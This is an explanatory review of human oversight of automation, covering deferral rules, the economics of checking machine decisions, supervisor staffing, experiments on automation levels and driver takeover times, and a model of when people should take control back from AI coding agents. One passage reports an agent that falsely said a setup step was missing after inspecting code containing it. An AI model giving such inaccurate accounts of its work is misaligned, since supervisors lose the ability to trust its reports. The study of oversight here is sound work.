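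Managers may find it hard to estimate the cost of each case the machine declines. They could instead set a maximum error rate for the cases it keeps, or a minimum share of cases it must handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the cutoff: the machine keeps cases whose expected error cost is below the cutoff and passes on those above it. A company whose review team has a fixed size can set the cutoff to match the number of cases the team can process. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses this situation.

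Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for handing a case to a person, however good or bad the person is at that case. Later work on "learning to defer" takes the person's mistakes into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a basic version, in which the machine hands a case to the expert only if the expert is at least as likely as the machine to get it right. A machine that is 60% sure of its answer should therefore keep a case that the expert would get right only half the time.

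The expert's strengths also affect what the machine should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups may fail to separate the classes in either. Training the model on only the smaller group and passing the larger one to the expert would work better.

The expert's time costs something too. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as the cost of the expert's errors plus a fixed fee for the consultation. If *p* is the machine's chance of error, *q* the person's, *C* the cost of an error and *c* the fee, the machine should pass on a case when

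(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *c*

### When a check is worth its cost

Often the person doesn't decide the case afresh but checks the machine's decision and corrects some share *d* of its errors. The chance of an error after the check is then *q* = (1 − *d*) × *p*, and the condition becomes

*d* × *p* × *C* > *c*

A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the error rate times the detection rate times the cost of an error.

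Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day about which invoices to pay, and 50 of them (0.5%) are wrong. Checking a decision costs $1.50 and catches 70% of errors. The software can also flag the 4% of cases where its confidence is lowest, which contain 80% of the errors. The table gives the daily cost, in dollars, of checking and of the remaining errors.

| Cost of an error | Detection when checking everything | No checks | Check everything | Check flagged cases only |
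|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 70% | 20,000 | 21,000 | 9,400 |
| 4,000 | 70% | 200,000 | 75,000 | 88,600 |
| 4,000 | 30% | 200,000 | 155,000 | 88,600 |

When an error costs 400 dollars, checking everything is slightly worse than checking nothing, because the checks cost 15,000 dollars and the 15 errors they miss cost another 6,000. The condition gives the same answer, since checking an average decision saves 0.7 × 0.005 × 400 = 1.40 dollars, less than the 1.50 it costs. But the risk of error varies widely between decisions. A flagged case has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves an average of 28 dollars, whereas checking an unflagged case saves only 29 cents. The company should therefore check only the 400 flagged cases, which costs 600 dollars and leaves 22 errors.

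Checking the 9,600 unflagged cases costs 14,400 dollars, or 1.50 dollars each, and catches seven more errors. If an error costs 4,000 dollars, each of these checks saves 2.92 dollars on average, so it pays to check everything. The extra checks are worth their cost only if an error costs more than about 2,060 dollars.

This result depends on the checkers staying alert. Attention tends to fall when there is little to find, and someone who checks everything sees one error in 200 decisions, compared with one in ten for someone who checks only flagged cases. If checking everything catches fewer than about 63% of errors, checking only the flagged cases is cheaper again. If it catches only 30%, the daily cost of checking everything rises to 155,000.

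The condition also leaves out the false alarms in Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis, which here are cases where a checker overturns a correct decision. Suppose this happens once in every 1,000 correct decisions and does as much harm as an error by the software. If each error costs 4,000, the cost of checking everything rises from 75,000 to 114,800, because the checkers create about ten new errors a day. The cost of checking only the flagged cases rises to about 90,000.

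Flagging has a similar weakness, since nine out of ten flagged invoices are correct. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the machine's advice. The effect is hard to avoid when errors are rare, because a machine that seldom misses an error will then raise mostly false alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a person and an automatic monitor as two imperfect detectors of the same problem. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the monitor alone, but that setting does not give the best results for the pair. The company should therefore adjust its flags by counting the errors left after review, not by measuring the software's accuracy alone.

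### How many supervisors

The number of remote supervisors needed depends on the total amount of work and on how long a machine can wait for help. An invoice can wait until the afternoon, but a stopped haul truck may be blocking a road. The calculation below suits machines with high autonomy, because they wait in a safe state. Under conditional autonomy, a machine may need a person within seconds, so even a short queue could be dangerous.

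Call centres estimate their staffing with a formula known as Erlang C, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. It uses the number of supervisors, *N*, and the workload, *A*, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the length of a call in hours:

*B* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

*P*(wait) = *B* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *B*)

The mean wait is this probability times the length of a call, divided by *N* − *A*.

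Suppose forty machines each call once every two hours and each call takes four minutes on average. That makes 20 calls an hour, which is enough work for 1.33 supervisors, so one could never keep up. With two supervisors, 53% of calls have to wait and the mean wait is 3.2 minutes, even though each supervisor is free a third of the time. Calls wait because they sometimes bunch up by chance. A third supervisor cuts the mean wait to 0.4 minutes and the share of calls that wait more than five minutes from 23% to 2%.

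Larger fleets need fewer supervisors per machine because chance variations partly cancel out. By the same formula, 400 such machines need 17 supervisors rather than 30 for a mean wait of about 0.3 minutes.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) reports an estimate of how many remote operators would be needed if all US driving were automated. It assumes that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test vehicles disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. Under these assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. About 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, or roughly 600 per operator. No jurisdiction required one operator per vehicle when Goodall wrote.

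Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently, in which case the chance that all forty machines in the example call within the same five minutes is less than one in 10⁵⁰. But machines at one site share weather, maps, a radio network, a power supply and software. Heavy rain could take every truck at a mine out of its operating domain at once, and a faulty map update could stop them all at the same junction. If all forty machines call at once, two supervisors need 80 minutes to help them all, and the average machine waits 38 minutes.

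When a single cause makes every machine call for help at once, the delays are longest in fleets with the fewest supervisors per machine. The 17 supervisors of the larger fleet would need 96 minutes to help all 400 machines, whereas three supervisors could help 40 machines in 56 minutes. Goodall makes the same point about Boston, where about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment. If a jammed radio signal or a false road closure stopped all of them, they would need nearly eight times as many operators as the estimate provides for the entire country.

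Such surges do happen. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports a "concentrated spike" in its driverless taxis' requests for confirmation during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. The order in which supervisors answer requests can matter too. A comment on that event from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so supervisors might have to free particular vehicles first instead of taking calls in the order they arrive, as a simple queue does.

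One request may also create several jobs. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model remote help in which software simulates several situations a vehicle might soon face and sends each one to a different operator, so the answers are ready before the vehicle gets there. Jobs then arrive in batches, and a manager has to decide whether all the jobs in a batch must start immediately or only one. Starting them all immediately takes more staff. Daw and colleagues still calculated that remote help needs substantially fewer people than a safety driver in every car.

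The formula also assumes that each supervisor handles one call at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated vehicles past road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel "within certain limits". Its participants were alert and rested, so it is unclear how many they could handle at the end of a shift.

To handle the surge without any of the forty machines waiting more than four minutes, a company would need twenty supervisors, more than eighteen of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It is usually cheaper to make waiting harmless, for example by adding lay-bys, or to stagger software updates so that a fault stops only a few machines at a time.

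### Handover as a choice over time

The deferral rule treats each decision separately, but an AI agent's errors may be linked. In one recorded coding session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. A supervisor who saw the first error might reasonably have watched the agent more closely for a while.

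Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, took this session as the starting point for a model of when to take control and when to give it back. A project runs for a fixed period in one of two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort to put into checking. In AI mode, the agent works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. AI mode is cheaper, but errors cluster, because each one raises the rate of further errors for a time:

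error rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × memory of recent errors

Each error adds to the memory, which then fades. Checking effort ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, errors no longer cause further errors, but the baseline error rate remains.

Every handover loses some value because the person must catch up with the work. The supervisor should switch modes only if the expected value of continuing in the other mode is higher by more than this loss. The larger the difference beyond that point, the more urgent the switch. The thresholds for taking control and returning it are therefore different, and between them the supervisor should stay in the current mode. Two projects of the same quality may require opposite decisions if one has just had a run of errors, or because a person already controls one of them.

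In the invoice example, the fee for bringing in a checker can determine whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose an error costs 400 dollars and is a sign that the error rate will be 5% for the next twenty decisions, instead of the usual 0.5%. Checking saves an average of 14 dollars per decision and costs 1.50, so checking all twenty gains 250 dollars before the fee. If the fee is 100 dollars, the company should bring in a checker. If the higher error rate lasts only five decisions, the gain is about 62 dollars, which is less than the fee, and the company should let the software continue.

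Yan and colleagues used 163 coding sessions from five software projects and 950 runs of a benchmark for AI agents to test whether errors cluster. In both sets, models that used information about earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. The evidence is only suggestive, because the coding sessions used for testing contained just 52 errors and the error labels were provisional.

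They then trained a supervisor program in a simulation. Its score combined project quality, costs and risk. All scores were negative, and closer to zero is better. Starting in AI mode, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. Starting in human mode, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control throughout. A version without the fading memory of errors scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than never switching.

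The share of time under human control varied widely with the assumptions:

| Setting | Human control, starting in AI mode | Human control, starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46% | 58% |
| Errors trigger others half as strongly | 1% | 5% |
| Errors trigger others 1.5 times as strongly | 74% | 98% |
| Fixed cost of human mode 25% lower | 76% | 100% (rounded) |
| Fixed cost of human mode 25% higher | 14% | 19% |
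| Handover fee doubled | 43% | 82% |

A fairly small increase in the cost of human mode is enough to shift the best arrangement from mostly human to mostly autonomous. The shift saves money, but errors rise. Projects that started in AI mode averaged 5.1 errors at the lower human-mode cost and 6.2 at the higher one. Doubling the handover fee made projects more likely to stay in the mode they started in.

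These percentages come from a simulation in which Yan and colleagues chose how well checking works, so a company could not use them as staffing targets. In the model, the supervisor sees every error as soon as it occurs. If errors were noticed late, they could build up, and longer periods of supervision might be worthwhile. The model also has no emergency stop. The supervisor chooses how urgently to seek a handover, but it comes after a random delay, which would be unacceptable for a truck heading towards a person.

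### Unknown rates, rare disasters and unflagged errors

All these calculations need an error rate, which companies seldom know precisely. If an auditor examines 1,000 invoices and finds five errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.2%. When an error costs 400, checking every invoice costs less than checking none if the rate is above 0.54%, so the audit can't establish which option is cheaper. The same problem affects the choice of which cases to pass on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class of case.

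Counting the errors that checkers find can be worse than having no figure. If the software makes 50 errors a day and checkers catch 70% of them, they report 35. If their attention slips and they catch only 30%, they report 15. The software then seems to have improved, so a manager might cut the number of checks.

Rare disasters are even harder to include in the calculation. Suppose the invoice software could make a mistake that costs 10 million dollars, but made none in a year of 3.65 million decisions. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as three in 3.65 million, which would add about 8 dollars to the expected cost of every decision. A check that caught 70% of such mistakes would easily be worth 1.50 dollars. If the true rate is one in a billion, which is also consistent with the clean year, the check would be worth less than a cent. Daw and colleagues cite an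 estimate by Kalra and Paddock that autonomous vehicles may have to drive up to hundreds of billions of miles to show with confidence that they are as reliable as human drivers.

Expected value also gives one loss of 10 million the same weight as 10,000 losses of 1,000, which is wrong for a company that the single loss would bankrupt. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria. A company might, for example, choose the arrangement whose worst possible loss is smallest, even if its average cost is higher.

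Flagging works only for errors that show some sign the machine can detect. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such systems, distinguishes two reasons to pass a case on. A case is ambiguous if the machine cannot learn the right answer for cases like it, for instance because two categories overlap. It is novel if it is too unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed. A machine may be confident about a novel case and still be wrong, so a flag based only on its confidence can miss the error. A separate filter that compares each case with the training data can catch novel cases, but it typically misses ambiguous ones.

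In the invoice example, ten errors a day are in unflagged invoices, which nobody checks. If a supplier introduced a new invoice format and the flagged share of errors fell from 80% to 40%, the checkers would see fewer errors, but the daily cost of checking only flagged invoices would rise from 88,600 to 144,600 if each error costs 4,000. The company could also check a random sample of unflagged invoices, but errors among them are so rare that 200 extra checks a day would normally find only about one a week.

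## Experiments that vary the level of automation

The calculations above assume that the share of errors a checker catches is fixed, but that share probably depends on how much of the task is automated. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail.

### Bainbridge's prediction

The idea behind these experiments comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them, but that designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, but the operator still has to notice that the automatic system has gone wrong, diagnose the fault and take over by hand.

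Taking manual control of a plant requires practice. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output rose or fell smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched a plant for years may control it like a beginner, and will have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally.

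Operators can also lose situation awareness within a single shift. An experiment lasting an hour or two can measure that loss, but not how years of monitoring affect their skills.

Christopher Wickens, an aviation psychologist, named the general prediction the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) said that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails. Specifically, a higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also reduce situation awareness, so that people perform worse once the automation fails.

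### Early experiments

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The level of automation ranged from the students making every decision to the program making every decision. The program then failed, and the students had to decide for themselves.

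In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, students with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to switching from working out an answer to watching a program produce one. Their results suggested that designers could avoid much of the harm by choosing a middle level of automation.

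Later experiments did not all agree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared levels of automation in a task that required continuous control. Routine performance, situation awareness and workload all rose with more automation, but performance after a failure hardly changed. Each experiment had so few participants that real disagreement was hard to tell from chance.

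### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. They searched for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18.

Comparing the 18 experiments first required ranking their degrees of automation. Work by hand ranked lowest. An aid ranked higher if it did more within one of the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to acting, or if it covered a later stage. These rules can't rank an aid that does a lot of analysis against one that does a little deciding, but none of the experiments made such a comparison.

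Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the results within each experiment and measured how well the two rankings matched, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. Tau is 1 if all three pairs agree, 0.33 if two agree and one disagrees, and −1 if all three disagree. Two conditions shared a rank unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them, and an adjusted formula allows for these ties. For example, tau is 0.82 if the most automated condition ranked above two others that tied.

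The table gives the average tau for each outcome. The *p*-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation made no difference.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
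| Second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All the averages with a *p*-value are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the gain in routine performance is well established. The average for performance after a breakdown comes from nine experiments, five of which found a loss. Five experiments found lower situation awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found an increase. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values and put every result except routine performance above the usual limit of 0.05.

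Tau also compares only the order of results, so an aid that saves two seconds gets the same score as one that halves the number of errors, provided both differences are significant. The meta-analysis therefore can't provide the detection rate a company needs to work out whether a check is worth its cost. The method may also understate the effects, since small experiments often miss real differences, which Onnasch and colleagues counted as ties.

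### The boundary between analysis and choice

Six of the experiments compared aids that only gather or analyse information with aids that also choose or carry out an action. The trade-off was much stronger in these six, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when the machine starts to choose the action. They linked this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. When a program chooses the valve settings, the operator no longer has to keep track of the plant to pick them, and can lose track without noticing.

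They also rejected the simple advice to prefer a middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. They recommended that people keep a part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery is a serious concern.

The evidence for the boundary is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The other four measured routine performance, workload or awareness. Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the boundary after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new experiments.

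If the boundary is real, it lies below conditional autonomy, because a machine that does the whole task already chooses and acts. The 18 experiments therefore provide evidence about the step up to conditional autonomy, but very little about the difference between conditional and high autonomy.

### Crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In their 2018 article *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately. The participants were military personnel in two of them, air traffic controllers in the third and airline pilots in the fourth. Only the pilots did better at the routine task with more automation, and one military group did worse. None of the four showed a significant loss of awareness or a worse response to failure.

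These experiments were small, so the lack of significant results is only weak evidence of no effect. One of the two military studies had six participants, and the other had three for each degree of automation. The 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better without the aid when it was unreliable, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a larger test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They worked with the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme with a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They analysed data from eight licensed operating crews who used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators follow the written steps for a job. The crews worked under four conditions, from following the procedure by hand to a high degree of automation.

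Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The crew were supposed to shut off the flow with a separate block valve. Then a disturbance occurred, such as a cooling pump stopping, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. The disturbance and the shutdown each set off the relief system again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced the problem three times.

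Crews handled the failure about as well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change significantly. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the prediction was that it would fall. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe an earlier simulator study in France that had similar results. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. However, most participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. In another Halden study, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers flagged 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of the process and had plant experts examine those cases.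 They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

Jamieson and Skraaning argued that designers of complex systems should not rely on the lumberjack effect. They also doubted that scales of automation levels help designers at all. Several airlines had based cockpit policies on a fixed ladder of levels but then dropped it, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a chief software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found levels of automation useful, and nobody did.

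### Five objections and the replies

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them were among the four researchers who wrote the 2014 meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and returned to the dispute in later articles.

The first objection was that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failure of the aid. In the simulator, a valve failed and the procedure system kept working. An aid that works properly might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the system could not move to the next step of the procedure, so the crew had to solve the problem without it.

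Jamieson and Skraaning seem to be right about industry on this point. A haul truck that stops in front of a rock isn't broken either, but someone still has to take over. However, when a stuck valve halts a procedure, the operator can see that something is wrong. The study didn't test a system that continues with a wrong action or gives wrong advice, like the truck that classifies a rock as dust. Loss of awareness should do the most harm in those cases.

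Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure is well validated for process plants. They had avoided the usual method, which freezes the simulator and quizzes the crew, because it interrupts the work. That is a fair reason for their choice, but the ratings still don't show whether operators knew the plant's current state. The reported rise in awareness is probably the weakest part of the study.

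With more automation, operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews may have disliked the new system or been unused to it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The fourth objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more scenarios, which raised the test's statistical power (its chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size) to 94%. They still found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). The larger analysis makes a large loss unlikely, but it could have missed a small one, which can matter in a nuclear plant.

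The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine gains and losses after a failure. But this does not explain why those losses did not appear.

### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) broadened the first objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, using three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They proposed three main types of failure. In an elementary failure, the automation stops or malfunctions, for example because it loses power. A systemic failure arises from how parts work together, as when a bad sensor leads a sound program to do the wrong thing. In an interaction breakdown, operators could not have understood the automation's behavior from what it showed them.

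Fifteen commentaries followed. Endsley, who had run the 1995 experiment, agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic test but accepted the other four objections to the nuclear study. She added that all four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that performance still varied a lot between scenarios and that some crews never found the solution. Endsley also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the proposed types of failure.

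Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that researchers should concentrate on what the display shows the crew, regardless of whether the automation has broken down or is working as designed. This focus may be more useful to an operator, because a program that follows its design but uses a false altitude reading appears to be working normally until someone compares the reading with another instrument.

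None of the commentaries defended the kinds of failure that experimenters normally use. Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, noted that many experiments, including Loft's own, present a fixed number of failures at random. Real automation tends to fail in particular conditions, such as heavy rain, which experienced operators can learn to recognise. Two contributors who had reviewed research on automated driving found only two studies with a systemic failure. Laboratory results could therefore be too pessimistic about how well operators detect familiar failures. They could also be too optimistic about rare, unexpected ones, because most experiments include several failures in one session and people are usually worst at detecting the first.

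### Two aids at once

Loft's group has since tested whether people notice a single, unexpected automation failure. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 192 people watch simulated air traffic for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. A lower-degree aid highlighted these conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts. A higher-degree aid resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and others had both.

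| Aids in use | Which aid failed? | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Higher only | Higher | Baseline |
| Both | Higher | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Lower only | Lower | 42 points higher |

When only the higher aid failed, people who also had working highlights noticed the problem 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights. The highlights showed them a conflict that the higher aid had left unresolved. When the highlights failed too, people were worse off than if they had never had highlights, apparently because they had stopped looking for conflicts that were not highlighted.

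The last row does not fit a simple version of the lumberjack effect, since people missed the failure of the lower-degree aid far more often than that of the higher-degree aid. This may be partly because the two failures looked different on the screen. Still, an aid that only directs attention can do a lot of harm when it fails, even though it falls on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed.

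If a mine wants a supervisor's screen to mark obstacles, the screen and the haul truck's interlock should use separate sensors so that they are unlikely to fail together.

### Changing the level during the work

The experiments so far kept the degree of automation fixed until something failed. Adaptive automation changes it during the work, for instance by taking over routine tasks when an operator is busy and handing them back when the operator has time. In theory, this could reduce workload without leaving the operator out of the loop for long.

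*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry, including process control and supervising several drones. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.35 means that a typical person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Improvement with adaptive automation (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
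|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, no figures given |

These numbers are less certain than their intervals suggest. Johnson gives them as approximate and does not list the 35 experiments, so other researchers can't check the selection. The safety figure includes awareness scores as well as responses to failures. The comparison group also mixes people who had fixed automation with people who had none, so some of the improvement may come from having automation at all rather than from changing its level.

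The benefit of changing the automation level seemed to depend on what triggered the change. Gains were largest when the system responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, smaller when it responded to events in the task, and smallest and least consistent when it responded to the operator's poor performance. In some experiments, responding to poor performance increased workload and anxiety, perhaps because people worried that they would lose control whenever they made a mistake. Johnson recommends showing why the system has changed mode and letting the operator override it quickly.

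Responding to an operator's state requires a reliable way to measure it. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 in which programs estimated people's mental workload. The programs were accurate for the people whose data had trained them, but applying them to new people remained difficult. About 28% of the studies used participants' own ratings after the task as the ground truth. A plant with rotating shifts would probably find event triggers easier to use, such as returning control to the operator before a planned change of product.

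Adaptive automation could also give operators regular practice at manual control, which Bainbridge thought they would lack. There is almost no evidence on whether this works, because only two of Johnson's 35 experiments tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### From students to trained operators

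The gain in routine performance is the finding most likely to hold in industry, since it also appeared in the French simulator study. Companies also have little reason to install automation that does not improve routine work or reduce workload.

The loss after a failure is much less certain. A student who learned a task that morning has little to fall back on when the aid stops, while a licensed crew has procedures, colleagues and years of experience with the plant. The Halden results suggest that these resources can offset much of the loss, at least when the failure is visible and the crew has time to respond. People who are driving or supervising machines may have only seconds to respond.

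Endsley argues that accidents show the effect outside the laboratory. In a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, she classed 58% as involving pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These cases show that the effect can occur in trained people using complex systems, but not how often, because the list leaves out flights on which pilots handled a failure well or automation prevented an accident.

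Experiments with trained people also measure different things. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), pilots reacted faster when they controlled the thrust themselves than in fully automated flight, and their workload did not rise significantly. Recordings of brain activity suggested that they were also less drowsy. This supports keeping an operator involved, although recovery takes more than a fast reaction. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between situation awareness and task performance, so awareness is also an incomplete indicator of how well an operator will perform.

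Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, writes that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators with well-defined tasks, and that nobody knows whether it holds for untrained members of the public using generative AI. The trained operators included students who had practised a laboratory task for only a few hours, but even they knew what the automation was supposed to do.

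Neither the student experiments nor the nuclear study tested Bainbridge's claim about fading skills. The Halden crews were new to the automated procedures and had presumably spent their careers following procedures by hand. Their success shows what practised operators can do with an unfamiliar aid, but it may not predict how their successors would perform after ten years of watching the system do the work, with only occasional training sessions in manual control. To find out, a company would have to test the same operators repeatedly over several years, using failures that trigger no alert.

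## Experiments on taking over and on checking AI agents

The nuclear crews at Halden had time to work out why a valve was stuck, but the standby driver of a conditionally automated vehicle may have only seconds to take over. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how people use that time. Approving an AI agent's work is a different job, because the agent has often finished several steps before the person looks at them. There are few experiments on that kind of checking, and they are recent.

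### How a takeover experiment works

A volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation steers and controls the speed. The experimenter gives the volunteer something else to do, such as reading, watching a film or typing on a phone. Then a sound, light or vibration signals the volunteer to take over, perhaps because two crashed cars are blocking the lane ahead.

The *time budget* is the time from the takeover request until the car would hit the obstacle or reach another limit of the system. The *takeover time* is the time from the request to the driver's first braking or steering. Many experimenters count steering only once the wheel has turned by 2 degrees, and braking only once the pedal has moved by 10%.

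Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, had 40 drivers complete four simulated drives each, with a time budget of 3 or 5 seconds and light or dense traffic. They divided each takeover into reaction, control and recovery phases, of which takeover time covers only the reaction phase.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of takeover times. It pools 129 studies with 4,556 participants and uses 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

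The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ between conditions, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. Drivers also differed more from one another in conditions with a longer average (a correlation of 0.82).

To find the causes of delay, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
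| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Side task on a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual side task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by light alone* | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |

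*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers with more time to take over take longer partly by choice, because they first check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. A long takeover time can therefore be a good sign. Some experiments found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time, for example with sensors that see further ahead, rather than aim for the shortest possible takeover.

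A handheld device delays the driver because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age made no consistent difference, even in studies that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70.

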